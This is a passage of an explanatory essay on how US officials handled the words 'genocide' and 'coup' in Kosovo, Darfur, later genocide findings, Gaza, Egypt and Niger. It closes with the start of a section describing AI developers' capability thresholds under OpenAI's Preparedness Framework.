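Officials could move quickly because "indicators of genocide" was a weaker claim than "acts of genocide." "Acts of genocide" implies that somebody has already acted with the required intent, while an indicator is a fact that only makes such intent more likely. Scheffer gave RFE/RL several examples, including the pattern of events in Kosovo, the history of the conflict, the character of Serbia's leaders, and what they had said about their intentions. Officials could therefore state as fact the crimes they were sure of and describe genocide as a risk. The ICJ later held that a serious risk of genocide is enough to start the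 duty to prevent it, so the phrase also drew attention to the right moment for action.

Harvard Magazine's *An End to Evasion*, a review of a book by Samantha Power, attributes the words to Scheffer. Buchwald and Keith describe a group of State Department officials reviewing the evidence and agreeing on the approach, so Scheffer may not have devised it alone, but he was its main public advocate. He wrote in his memoir that the approach had ended reporters' questions about genocide. That may slightly overstate its effect, since one reporter seemed to suspect that the tentative wording was a way around the Convention. Some senior officials also spoke of genocide more directly during the bombing. The United States never formally concluded that genocide had occurred in Kosovo.

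### Whether the will to act explains the wording

The phrase may have been easy to use simply because NATO was already bombing. Buchwald and Keith accept much of this argument. Campaigners had less need to press for a label when the government was acting, and officials repeatedly said that the case for the bombing did not depend on a finding of genocide. Officials also had more reason to exaggerate the crimes than to play them down. Because the bombing came first, the phrase cannot have caused the intervention.

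The Clinton administration still wanted to avoid sending ground troops, however. In *Statement on Kosovo Genocide*, issued on the day of Scheffer's briefing, Burkhalter (1999) of the campaign group Physicians for Human Rights saw "clear signs that another genocide is unfolding" and criticised Clinton for ruling out ground troops. Officials spoke of indicators of genocide even though campaigners could use those words to demand more than bombing. This counts only slightly against the objection, because the government could point to a large military operation.

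Two less famous cases support the objection more strongly. In the spring of 1995 Robert Krueger, the American ambassador to Burundi, began calling the killings there genocide. The State Department tried to dissuade him, and a friend there told him that filling his cables with "the F-word" would cause less consternation. In 1996 the United States appointed a special envoy and offered to airlift peacekeepers, and senior officials began to speak publicly of genocide in Burundi. In the summer of 1995 Christopher himself approved a finding that Iraq had committed genocide against its Kurds in 1988. Because those killings were over, nobody was going to demand that he send troops to stop them. He approved the finding to help persuade other countries to sue Iraq, already an American adversary, and the department did not publicise it.

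Officials had also used language about risk when discussing Bosnia. At his confirmation hearing, Christopher spoke of "near-genocidal conditions, or perhaps genocidal conditions", which was close to what Scheffer said about Kosovo, but he became more guarded once he was responsible for the policy. In April 1994, the phrase "indicators of genocide" would have fitted what officials knew about Rwanda, and they could have used it without waiting for proof of intent. They would probably have avoided it as they avoided "genocide", because it would have led to the same questions about what the United States would do.

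## Darfur in 2004 and the genocide findings since

On 9 September 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that Sudan's government and its allied militias had committed genocide in the western region of Darfur, and that it might still be going on. American officials had hedged over Bosnia, Rwanda and Kosovo, but Powell used the word "genocide" plainly and named the perpetrators. He also said the finding did not oblige the United States to do anything new.

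The war had begun in February 2003, when rebels who complained that Darfur was poor and powerless attacked army posts and a provincial capital. The government responded by bombing villages and supporting Arab militias, the Janjaweed, who attacked the region's non-Arab population. By August 2004, according to the State Department's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur*, more than 405 villages had been completely destroyed. About 200,000 people had fled to Chad, and another 1.2 million were displaced within Sudan. When Powell spoke, PBS NewsHour's *Powell Declares Killing in Darfur 'Genocide'* (2004) put the death toll at about 50,000.

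### The memo of 25 June 2004

State Department officials readily accepted the milder term "ethnic cleansing" for the attacks. The human rights bureau proposed it in April, before a session of the UN Human Rights Commission, and a senior official agreed within days. "Genocide" was harder to apply because the attackers might have wanted to drive people off the land without destroying them as a group, and few outsiders could get into Darfur to find out.

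The department therefore planned to send investigators to interview refugees in Chad. Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage, had to authorise the trip. Buchwald and Keith explain that sending the team would attract attention and pressure the department to announce a conclusion, whatever the refugees said. Armitage wanted to know beforehand what a finding of genocide would commit the government to.

William Taft, the legal adviser, and the heads of three other offices replied on 25 June. In *Genocide and Darfur*, Taft, Craner and colleagues (2004) advised that, on the available facts, a genocide determination would have "no immediate legal" consequences for the United States, as opposed to moral, political or policy ones. They relied on the department's long-standing view that the duty to prevent genocide applies only within a country's own borders. They also told Armitage that a finding could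 "act as a spur" to other governments to respond faster and more forcefully.

Taft and his colleagues cited Bosnia as a precedent on intent. There, they wrote, the secretary had "imputed genocidal intent" from the nature and scale of the atrocities that accompanied ethnic cleansing. If Powell did the same, he would not need evidence that Sudan's leaders had ordered a group's destruction. The memo's writers also stated, mistakenly, that Sudan had not joined the Genocide Convention. It had joined in 2003, and Powell got this right in September.

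State Department lawyers had given the same advice about Rwanda in May 1994 that the memo gave about Darfur, so it is misleading to contrast the memo with the Pentagon's "do something" paper of 1994, as writers often do. The National Security Archive's *Characterization of Darfur violence as "genocide" had no "legal consequences" for U.S* (2011) presented the two as "Different Conclusions" and described Powell as free of the word's legal implications. Buchwald and Keith say it is not fully clear why officials took more notice of the advice in 2004. One likely reason is that Armitage asked for it at the start, before a rumour about the law could spread.

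The larger difference was in what senior officials wanted. President George W. Bush had written "not on my watch" in the margin of a memo about Clinton's response to Rwanda. Lorne Craner, who ran the human rights bureau, remembered Powell telling him, "There is not going to be another Rwanda." They also had reasons to keep quiet. Sudan was helping the United States against terrorists, and Powell had worked hard for a peace agreement that its government was close to reaching with rebels in the south. By the summer he was frustrated enough with the government's conduct in Darfur to risk both the agreement and Sudan's help. The legal advice made it safer to say "genocide," but it would probably have made little difference to a secretary who did not want to say it.

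### What the refugees reported

The investigators worked in eastern Chad in July and August. Most were independent experts whom a private group, the Coalition for International Justice, had recruited. They chose a sector of a refugee camp at random, started from a fixed point and went to every tenth dwelling. There they listed the adults, picked one at random and interviewed that person in private with a translator. They completed 1,136 interviews, and the State Department's intelligence bureau compiled the results:

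- 61 per cent had seen a family member killed.
- About four-fifths had seen their village completely destroyed, and two-thirds reported bombing from the air.
- Roughly half said that soldiers and Janjaweed had attacked together. A quarter said that soldiers had attacked alone, and 14 per cent that the Janjaweed had.
- About a third had heard the attackers use racial insults.
- Of 400 people whom the team asked about rebels, nearly nine in ten said there had been no rebel activity in or near their village before the attack.

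The last result weakened the government's best defence, that it was fighting an insurgency. The insults, such as "Kill the slaves", suggested that the attackers chose their victims by ethnicity. Because soldiers were present in three-quarters of the attacks, the government could not easily blame the militias alone.

The survey was much better evidence than American officials had had in 1994, but it covered only people who had reached Chad. The Fur, the largest non-Arab group in Darfur, made up just 8 per cent of those interviewed. Powell told the senators that the team had interviewed 1,136 of the 2.2 million people affected by the violence, which could give the impression that the sample represented all of them. Refugees could describe what attackers did and shouted but not what their commanders intended. Burning a village and letting most of the inhabitants escape is consistent with a plan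 to empty the land.

### Powell's decision

The lawyers did not think the evidence settled the matter. On 11 August, *US State Dept.: Sudan genocide hard to prove* (Schweid, 2004) reported that the department was telling Congress it would be difficult to prove that Sudan's government was trying to destroy the non-Arab population. Buchwald and Keith quote the legal adviser's view of the facts after the survey: "We can justify it one way, or we can justify it the other." Pierre Prosper, the ambassador for war crimes issues, recalled finding the evidence of genocide overwhelming, though he said the best evidence of intent came from a source other than the refugees. If that source was secret intelligence, it would explain why Powell said so little about intent in public.

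Congress had already declared the atrocities genocide in July and called on the administration to do the same. Powell read the material and discussed it at length with his advisers. According to a scholar who later interviewed him, he chose the word because he believed it would push the UN Security Council to respond. Officials in 1994 had feared that the word would create pressure to act, so both decisions depended partly on its expected consequences.

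*The Crisis in Darfur* (Powell, 2004), the text of the testimony, presents the genocide finding near the end, after a long account of American diplomacy and aid. Powell said that the attackers' intent "may be inferred from their deliberate conduct" and did not elaborate. He then told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination", because the United States was already doing everything it could. He asked them not to be too preoccupied with the designation, since the people of Darfur needed help whatever anyone called their situation.

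Powell did announce some measures. The State Department had found $20.5 million towards a larger African Union monitoring mission, which then had 125 monitors and 305 soldiers in a region about four-fifths the size of Texas. American diplomats were circulating a draft resolution that raised the possibility of sanctions on Sudan's oil. Both would have gone ahead without the genocide finding. The Washington Times (2004) reported that there was no prospect of American troops going to Darfur and that Powell saw little more to do on sanctions.

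Powell connected only one step to the finding, a request for a UN investigation. He had disclaimed the disputed duty in Article I of the Convention, but he made this request on the spot for the United States and called it an "obligation" under Article VIII, although that article makes such requests optional.

### The UN commission's contrary finding

The Security Council agreed to an investigation within days. In October, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed five commissioners and gave them three months, according to his covering letter to the United Nations' *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Darfur to the Secretary-General* (2005). Antonio Cassese, an Italian judge, led the commission.

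The commissioners concluded in January 2005 that the government "has not pursued a policy of genocide". Buchwald and Keith quote their reason: "the crucial element of genocidal intent appears to be missing", at least among the central authorities. But the commissioners found that government forces and the Janjaweed had committed crimes under international law, and said such crimes could be as serious as genocide. UN News' *UN commission finds Sudanese Government responsible for crimes in Darfur* lists murder, torture, rape and the destruction of villages among them.

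The commission disagreed with Powell less than the headlines suggested. Cornwell (2005) noted in *Darfur Killings Not Genocide, Says UN Group* that the commission had also named individuals who might have acted with "genocidal intent". Both therefore allowed that someone might have committed genocide in Darfur, but they differed over whether the government was responsible. Five years later, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, on charges that included genocide. This lent Powell some support, though a warrant requires much less proof than a conviction.

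In 2005, however, the commission's answer damaged the American position. Human Rights House's *Sudan* reported that Henry Hyde, who chaired the House committee on foreign affairs, accused the commission of "semantics". Powell had expected an American finding to persuade other governments, but many were already sceptical of the United States because it had recently gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

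### What the word achieved in Darfur

The clearest result was the UN investigation and the ICC referral that followed. The commissioners rejected the word "genocide" but recommended that the Security Council refer Darfur to the court. The Bush administration was hostile to the court and could have vetoed the referral, but in March 2005 it abstained. Buchwald and Keith think Powell's statement contributed to the abstention, since it would have been awkward to accuse a government of genocide and then protect it from prosecutors. The court did not convict anyone over Darfur until October 2025, when it found a Janjaweed commander, Ali Kushayb, guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

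The word also seems to have mattered in American politics. According to Buchwald and Keith, the scholar Rebecca Hamilton traced the growth of the Save Darfur campaign to the genocide finding. The campaign attracted unprecedented numbers of Americans, and as it grew, news coverage increased and Congress became more willing to pay for peacekeepers. It is hard to say how much of this came from Powell's testimony, because campaigners and members of Congress had been using the word before he did.

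The effect outside the United States was small. Before the testimony, Nina Bang-Jensen, whose organisation had recruited the interviewers, predicted that the word "should change the dynamics of the negotiations" at the UN, according to a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. But Sudan's government did not yield, and China and Russia continued to protect it in the Security Council. The war in Iraq took attention and resources that the administration might otherwise have given to Darfur.

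The death toll cannot show whether the genocide finding saved lives. *Darfur Crisis*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared six estimates of the toll, the highest of which was about 400,000 deaths between February 2003 and August 2005. The estimates covered different populations and periods, and the auditors thought they could be more accurate.

Powell had said that genocide "may still be occurring", so for years journalists and campaigners asked later officials whether it was. When officials declined to say yes, there was an outcry, and more than once the government then affirmed that the genocide was continuing. Nobody had a practical way to repeat the analysis behind Powell's finding every few months, and the answer came to depend on whether the speaker wanted to negotiate with Sudan or condemn it.

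### The findings since 2004

Four more genocide findings followed over the next two decades. The months in the table are counted from the first serious reports of the crimes, and the date of those reports is a matter of judgement in each case.

| Finding | Months from first serious reports | Action announced with it | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, September 2004 | About 10, from late 2003 | Request for a UN investigation; money for African Union monitors | Helped lead to the ICC referral; the attacks continued |
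| Islamic State, March 2016 | 19, from the siege of Mount Sinjar in August 2014 | No major new measure | None clearly separate from the war already under way |
| China's treatment of Uyghurs, January 2021 | About 40, from reports of mass detention in September 2017 | No new sanctions | Cited for the diplomatic boycott of the 2022 Beijing Olympics; no change of policy by China |
| Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, March 2022 | 55, from the army's attacks of August 2017 | Nearly $1 million for UN investigators | Little visible; the army was already in power and under sanctions |
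| Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, January 2025 | About 19, from the massacres in West Darfur in June 2023 | Sanctions on the group's leader and seven companies | The group fought on and captured El Fasher in October 2025, killing many civilians |

The United States accepted no legal duty as a result of any of these findings, yet each took longer than the 65 days between the Rwandan president's death and Christopher's remark in Istanbul. This counts against any simple claim that a legal duty delays the use of the word "genocide". The comparison is uneven because the killing in Rwanda was faster and its purpose easier to see. But officials evidently had other reasons to wait, several of which appear in the four later cases.

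After the jihadist group Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, American officials struggled to decide which victims a genocide finding should cover. In August 2014, President Obama sent aircraft to Mount Sinjar to prevent what he called "a potential act of genocide" against the Yezidis, a religious minority. He did so without a finding of genocide. Officials later readily agreed that the group meant to destroy the Yezidis. Christians were a harder case because the group's doctrine allowed them to live if they paid a tax. Christian organisations argued that the tax was a sham and submitted a 278-page study. American diplomats in the region worried about setting one group of victims against another.

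Congress ended the argument in December 2015 by requiring an evaluation within ninety days. Secretary of State John Kerry announced his finding on 17 March 2016, the last day allowed, and named the Yezidis, Christians and Shia Muslims as victims. He had told Congress in February that he had asked for "some reevaluation", which suggests that the first analysis had not covered Christians. He never explained the legal basis for including them.

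On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced a finding that China had committed genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in its Xinjiang region. The State Department's lawyers disagreed with him. *Foreign Policy* reported a month later that they had seen evidence of crimes against humanity but not enough to prove genocide. There was no evidence of mass killing, so much of the case rested on forced sterilisation and birth control. Preventing births can count as genocide, but only with the required intent. Bellinger, the department's legal adviser from 2005 to 2009, explains in *What the 'Genocide' Label Means for U.S. Foreign Policy* that its lawyers have generally read the definition strictly.

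Pompeo's successor, Antony Blinken, agreed with the finding, and in December 2021 the White House cited genocide as a reason for not sending officials to the Beijing Olympics. The same month, Congress barred imports from Xinjiang unless the importer could show that they were not made with forced labour. The House of Representatives had passed a similar bill four months before Pompeo announced the finding, so the finding had less influence on the law than the timing suggests.

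Myanmar is the clearest example of delay for diplomatic reasons. The department commissioned interviews with Rohingya refugees in early 2018, modelled on the Darfur survey, and published the results that September without a legal conclusion. The organisation that did the interviews examined the same evidence and in December called the violence genocide. Blinken did not do so until March 2022, when the United States had little left to protect in its relations with Myanmar. Thirteen months earlier, the army had overthrown the civilian government that Washington had hoped to encourage.

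Blinken's January 2025 finding of genocide in Sudan came closest to carrying a penalty. The Rapid Support Forces, a militia that grew out of the Janjaweed, had been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023 and had massacred the Massalit, one of the peoples attacked in 2004. The accompanying sanctions applied to companies based in the United Arab Emirates but not to the Emirati government, an American partner that denies Sudan's charge of arming the militia.

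Some officials also stopped asking for findings because they were disappointed with Darfur. Buchwald and Keith describe State Department staff who considered seeking one for South Sudan and the Central African Republic after 2013 but decided against it, partly because the work would take too long and partly because they remembered how little the Darfur finding had changed. Around 2012, the department investigated atrocities elsewhere in Sudan but kept the results private because it feared the government would retaliate against refugees or block food aid.

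### Whether naming replaced acting

Powell's critics thought he had devalued the word "genocide". Eric Reeves, an American academic who campaigned on Sudan, argued the day after the testimony, in *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004), that Powell had reduced the duty to prevent genocide to almost nothing. Reeves thought the Convention was less likely ever to serve its main purpose if a government could meet that duty by referring the matter to a UN already discussing a resolution. Buchwald and Keith report a more practical complaint from others, that announcing a genocide looks like action, takes little effort, and may relieve the pressure to do something harder.

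By January 2008, the Bush administration had been calling Darfur a genocide for more than three years, and President Bush was still appointing envoys. That month he said of Darfur, "Once you label it 'genocide' you obviously have to do something about it," which gave the critics some support.

Powell's defenders can answer that he did not use the word "genocide" as a substitute for stronger action. The United States had brokered a ceasefire in April 2004, obtained a Security Council resolution in July and provided $211 million in aid by early September. Powell said that no new action followed because he thought the existing policy was right. To show that the finding replaced something stronger, a critic would have to identify a measure that officials were ready to take and then dropped. Sending troops would not count, because the administration had ruled that out before the finding.

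Naming the crime may also have value even when no action follows. Avril Haines and John Bellinger, who chaired the advisory group for Buchwald and Keith's study, wrote in 2019 that the work behind a finding can establish a historical record, prepare for prosecutions and assure victims that people believe them. But they ranked action above naming and warned against letting the legal debate delay it. During the Darfur crisis, Samantha Power, whose reporting had shamed officials over Rwanda, similarly said that the argument over semantics was distracting people from how to save lives.

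The defenders are right about September 2004, but the critics have the stronger case about the years that followed. Once officials had said publicly that using the word created no duty to act, they could accuse Sudan, Islamic State, China and Myanmar of genocide without changing what they were doing. *Talking about Darfur* (Mariner, 2004) quotes Powell as saying, "We have learned from Rwanda." His department had learned to use the word, which had some value for victims and prosecutors but gave little protection to people who were still in danger.

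### The refusal to apply the word to Gaza

The United States has been much less willing to use the word "genocide" about a government it supports. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel fought a war in Gaza that killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. President Joe Biden said in May 2024 that what was happening was not genocide. President Donald Trump took the same position when reporters asked him in August 2025.

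The dispute is about intent. Those who reject the charge argue that Israel was trying to defeat Hamas and free hostages, that Hamas fought from among civilians, and that an army that intended to destroy a people would not tell them to leave before attacking. In their view, even unlawful attacks and restrictions on aid would be war crimes, not genocide. In September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from leaders' statements and from conduct such as withholding food and medical care. Israel rejected the report as false.

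The commission used a stricter standard for inferring intent than Powell had for Darfur, where he relied on "deliberate conduct" and his lawyers could have justified a finding either way. The commission could still have applied its standard badly and reached the wrong conclusion. But American officials can hardly object to inferring intent from conduct when Powell did the same, and neither Biden nor Trump published an analysis like the one he released.

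In 2019, before the war, Buchwald and Keith listed considerations that make American officials reluctant to pursue a finding of genocide, including harm to an important relationship and pressure to take unwanted action. Both apply unusually strongly to Israel. The United States also supplies Israel with weapons, so a finding would raise the question of whether the United States was complicit, which never arose over Darfur. The department's narrow reading of the duty to prevent genocide would not settle that question, because the Convention makes complicity a separate offence.

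## The word "coup" in US aid law: Egypt in 2013 and Niger in 2023

State Department lawyers advised in 1994 and again in 2004 that saying "genocide" would not oblige the United States to do anything. The word "coup" is different because a law requires the United States, when soldiers overthrow an elected leader, to cut off certain aid to the government that replaces him. After the Egyptian army removed an elected president in 2013, the Obama administration said it did not have to decide whether a coup had taken place, and it never decided. After soldiers seized power in Niger in 2023, the Biden administration took almost eleven weeks to decide.

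### What section 7008 requires

Section 7008 of the law that funds American foreign aid each year bars direct aid to a country's government if the "duly elected head of government is deposed" by a military coup or decree, or by a coup "in which the military plays a decisive role". The current text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025). It does not define "duly elected". Congress passed the first version in 1984 for El Salvador alone and extended it to all countries the following year.

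In practice, the rule mainly stops military aid run by the State Department. Pentagon programmes that train and equip foreign forces usually stop as well, because a separate law forbids them from providing help that any other law prohibits. Aid to promote democracy can continue, and Congress has exempted humanitarian aid, some health funds, education and counternarcotics work. The rule covers only aid to governments, so it does not affect money for charities and other private groups.

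The restriction is hard to end. According to Lawfare's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*, written before Congress added a waiver, it could end only after the secretary of state certified that a democratically elected government had taken office. Thailand waited five years after its 2014 coup, and the restriction on Sudan dates from 1989.

The section does not specify who decides whether a coup has occurred, or by when. In practice, the State Department decides. A later analysis in Lawfare points out that the aid cut-off depends on a factual assessment involving the department's lawyers. Officials have avoided the word "coup" even though, according to the analysis, using it does not trigger the cut-off.

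US officials had found ways around the rule before 2013. When soldiers arrested the president of Honduras in 2009 and flew him into exile, the State Department called it a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", a distinction much like the one between "genocide" and "acts of genocide". Congress later removed "military" from the section's title. After a coup in Niger in 2010, the department suggested that the president was no longer duly elected because he had extended his rule unlawfully. In both cases, the Congressional Research Service notes, officials suspended aid anyway, but because they had not invoked the section, they could restart programmes when they chose.

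### Egypt in 2013

On 3 July 2013, after huge protests, the Egyptian army deposed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president. It suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.5 billion a year, which *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) describes as its largest aid package after Israel's. The aid was tied to Egypt's peace treaty with Israel, and part of the money went to American arms manufacturers.

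Five days later, reporters asked the president's press secretary, Jay Carney, whether Morsi's removal was a coup. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney, 07/08/2013* (2013), he cited the millions of Egyptians who had wanted Morsi gone, then said that "there are significant consequences that go along with this determination" and that cutting off aid immediately would not be in America's interest. He would not say whether the review would take days, weeks or months.

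On 25 July William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, told members of Congress in private that the administration would not make a finding on whether the overthrow in Egypt was a coup. A senior official told The New York Times that the government would not call it a coup or deny that it was one, but would "just not say" (*Aid to Egypt Can Keep Flowing, Despite Overthrow, White House Decides*, 2013).

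The State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, had to defend this the next day. *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013) reproduces much of the exchange. Psaki said that "the law does not require us to make a formal determination" and that making one was not in the national interest. She acknowledged that a finding "would be a certain trigger". A reporter asked whether officials had privately decided that it was a coup, since the law did not distinguish between public and private decisions. Psaki said officials had determined that they did not need to make a determination. She answered "Yes" when the reporter asked whether that was public or private.

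Psaki was right that section 7008 does not order anyone to make a finding, but the ban does not depend on one. The section bars aid to a government whose elected head "is deposed" by a coup. If the army's action was a coup, the ban applied from 3 July, whether or not an American official said so. The administration treated the lack of a deadline as permission never to decide whether a coup had taken place.

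One reporter told Psaki that the administration could have asked Congress for a waiver or an exception for Egypt, which would have been plainly legal. Congress later provided an exception, making aid to Egypt available from the 2014 budget year, with conditions, "notwithstanding" other laws.

This evasion worked better than "acts of genocide" had in 1994. Christopher's officials could not explain the distinction they had to defend, and a reporter exposed this with a single question. Reporters mocked Psaki's answer, but nobody could refute it by pointing to events in Cairo, because she had made no claim about them.

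The administration did hold back some aid. The day before Burns's briefings, it had delayed a delivery of four F-16 fighter jets, according to the Associated Press' *Obama administration won't use 'coup' for Egypt* (2013). In August, WRVO (2013) relayed a report that government lawyers had chosen to observe the restriction temporarily, "as if there had been a coup designation". On 9 October the State Department announced a partial suspension. *US State Dept Releases Details of Suspension of Some Aid to Egypt* (2013), from the Atlantic Council, contains the department's statement that it would withhold large weapons systems and cash until there was "credible progress" towards an elected civilian government. The suspended aid included F-16s, tank kits, Harpoon missiles, Apache helicopters and $260 million in cash (Washington Times, 2013). Spare parts, military training and help with counterterrorism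 and border security continued.

Officials briefing Congress that week still refused to use what they called "the C word". According to Arab News' *US quietly observes coup law on Egypt aid, but shuns term*, they said they had quietly decided to respect the law. President Obama needed Congress's permission to spend the remaining money and did not want to irritate its members. Egypt therefore lost a good deal of aid without a finding that a coup had occurred. The administration avoided a cut-off whose extent and duration the law would have set.

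### Niger in 2023

On 26 July 2023 soldiers in Niger confined President Mohamed Bazoum to his palace and announced that they had removed him. Bazoum was elected and the soldiers were plainly in charge, so officials could not reuse the arguments they had made for Honduras and for Niger in 2010. But Niger was the centre of American counterterrorism operations in the region. The United States had more than a thousand soldiers there, and Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, put past American military assistance at more than $500 million and the cost of one air base at more than $100 million.

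For the next eleven weeks, American officials used words other than "coup" to condemn the takeover. On the first day, Secretary of State Antony Blinken called it an "effort to seize power by force". In August, the U.S. State Department's *Acting Deputy Secretary Nuland's Trip to Niger* (2023) referred to an "extra-constitutional attempt to seize power", although the soldiers had by then held power for days. The department's *Secretary Blinken's Meeting with West African Partners on the Situation in Niger* mentioned a "complex political crisis".

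On 10 October, 76 days after the takeover, the department announced that "a military coup d'etat has taken place". Most of the action had come earlier. According to the statement, which allAfrica reproduced, on 5 August the government had paused programmes worth nearly $200 million. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, had suspended a $302 million transport project. Together, the two sums come to slightly more than $500 million, the amount that The EastAfrican's *US says Niger military staged coup, slashes aid* (2023) reported as cut off. The Pentagon had also suspended its cooperation with Niger's forces shortly after the takeover, according to Lopez's *U.S. Says July Ouster of Niger's Government Was a Coup*.

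The government therefore took ten days to pause much of the aid and 76 days to use the word "coup". By waiting, officials could still choose when to resume the aid and which concessions to accept in return. Over Rwanda, by contrast, officials avoided action as well as the word "genocide".

### Whether higher costs meant longer delays

Officials seem able to make a finding quickly when it has few consequences for them, as in Myanmar. The army seized power there on 1 February 2021, and the State Department announced the next day that it had assessed this to be a coup. Little American aid went to Myanmar's government. The same department did not declare until March 2022 that the army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya were genocide.

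Other cases allow a rougher comparison. *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a "Coup d'Etat"* (2024), published in the *American Journal of International Law*, also gives the dates of the findings on Burkina Faso and Gabon in its notes.

| Country | Coup | Finding | Days | Aid at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1 February 2021 | 2 February 2021 | 1 | Little to the government |
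| Burkina Faso | 24 January 2022 | By 19 February 2022 | At most 26 | Nearly $160 million |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | 23 October 2023 | 54 | Much less than in Niger |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | 10 October 2023 | 76 | About $500 million |
| Egypt | 3 July 2013 | None | – | About $1.5 billion a year |

In the four cases other than Gabon, the delay grew with the amount of aid. If the two were unrelated, the cases would still fall in this order by chance one time in 24. That would be suggestive in a random sample, but these are among the best-known cases, and some are well known because officials delayed. The aid figures are also not strictly comparable, since some are annual and others cover multi-year projects.

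Gabon does not fit the pattern. Officials took twice as long to find that a coup had occurred there as they had for Burkina Faso, and they did so thirteen days after making the same finding for Niger. They may have been unwilling to use the word "coup" for Gabon while they were refusing to use it for Niger, much as officials in 1994 chose their words on Rwanda to match their words on Bosnia.

The countries differed in more than money. Niger had American bases, and although Section 7008 did not require the troops to leave, officials could reasonably fear that an angry junta would expel them. The protests in Egypt gave officials a political reason to hesitate that they did not have in Myanmar. Different administrations made the decisions on Egypt and Niger.

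Officials' statements at the time are better evidence than the dates. Carney publicly gave the "significant consequences" as a reason for taking time over the Egypt finding, and Psaki called a finding a trigger. For Rwanda, the equivalent remarks were in internal papers that the government released years later. Together with the refusal to decide on Egypt, these statements leave little doubt that the statute influenced whether officials used the word. The five cases are too few to show how long a given consequence delays a finding.

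### The argument from leverage

Officials defended the delay over Niger as a way to restore civilian rule. Blinken warned on 29 July that American assistance was "clearly in jeopardy". In October, officials said they had exhausted all avenues, including urging the soldiers to restore civilian rule within four months, as the constitution required (Mednick and Copp, 2023, *The US declares the ousting of Niger's president a coup and suspends*).

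The argument has some force, because a threat to end aid is useful only while the people threatened can still prevent it. Once the State Department makes a finding, it cannot lift the restriction in return for a smaller concession, such as Bazoum's release or a date for elections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for policymakers, warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into a "fait accompli", and that declaring one late, or never, can signal acceptance.

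Delaying the coup finding did not work in Niger. The soldiers kept power, and in March 2024 they ended military cooperation with the United States and ordered American troops out. But the European Union cut off aid immediately, and West African governments imposed sanctions and threatened to use force, without returning Bazoum to power. There is little reason to think that an American finding in July would have done so.

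The argument is weaker for Egypt. The administration claimed that continued aid gave it influence over the transition, but Psaki said it had no plan ever to make a finding, so Egypt's generals had little reason to fear one. Any leverage had to come from the suspensions that officials chose to impose. Senator John McCain thought applying the law would itself have put pressure on the new government. Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the army chief who had removed Morsi, became president the following year.

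Critics of the later policy on Niger argue that sanctions and public demands pushed military governments towards Russia and China, according to Semafor's *US eyes rebuilding relations with West African juntas*. The Trump administration has been rebuilding relations with those governments. Alexander Noyes of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Elimian (2026) in *Debatable*, supports talking to them but wants a return to civilian rule as a condition of security aid. He says the United States should be "quick and consistent" in calling out coups.

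### The waiver

Before the 2023 budget year, section 7008 had no general waiver, although presidents had sometimes received waivers for particular countries, such as the one George W. Bush used for Pakistan in 2007. For 2023, Congress allowed the secretary of state to waive the restriction on individual programmes by certifying that doing so was in the national security interest. The secretary must first consult other agencies, and must consult and notify Congress before spending the money. Congress's stated aim was to "improve consistency and transparency".

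The waiver should have made prompt findings easier, because officials could now call a takeover a coup and still keep a programme they considered essential. It was already law when soldiers seized power in Niger, but the finding there took nearly three times as long as the one on Burkina Faso had without it. The option of a waiver was therefore not enough to produce a quick finding, though it may still have had some effect, since the stakes in Niger were higher. A waiver restores aid only to selected programmes, and officials may also have worried about how Niger's soldiers would react to the word "coup".

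The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to provide maritime security assistance to Gabon. The Congressional Research Service has since raised the possibility of setting a deadline for coup findings, or of giving Congress or independent third parties a role in making them. A deadline would have closed the gap in the law that the Obama administration used in 2013. Moving the decision outside the State Department would go further, because the people judging the facts would no longer be responsible for relations with the country.

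A different risk is that easy waivers become routine, as has happened with another restriction on aid to Egypt. Congress makes part of the country's military aid conditional on human rights, but *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320 million in military aid* (Price and Lee, 2026) reports that administrations of both parties now routinely waive the condition. The Biden administration did so in September 2024, citing Egypt's help over the war in Gaza. Secretary of State Marco Rubio did so two years later, citing its help over the war with Iran. Officials can release the money without denying that Egypt abuses human rights, and the State Department has itself pointed to credible reports of torture there.

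## AI developers' danger levels and the duties attached to them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, have each published a policy that names dangerous abilities a model might acquire, sets capability thresholds for them, and commits the company to certain steps once a model reaches one. The company tests the model, decides whether it has reached a threshold and carries out the steps itself. It can also rewrite the policy, whereas the State Department neither wrote the Genocide Convention or section 7008 nor could change them. The company loses money if the steps delay a product. Both companies have applied safeguards for a danger level before they had proof that a model had reached it, even though the Rwanda and Egypt cases suggest that a company in this position would be very slow to call its own model dangerous.

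### How the two policies work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a danger of such harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

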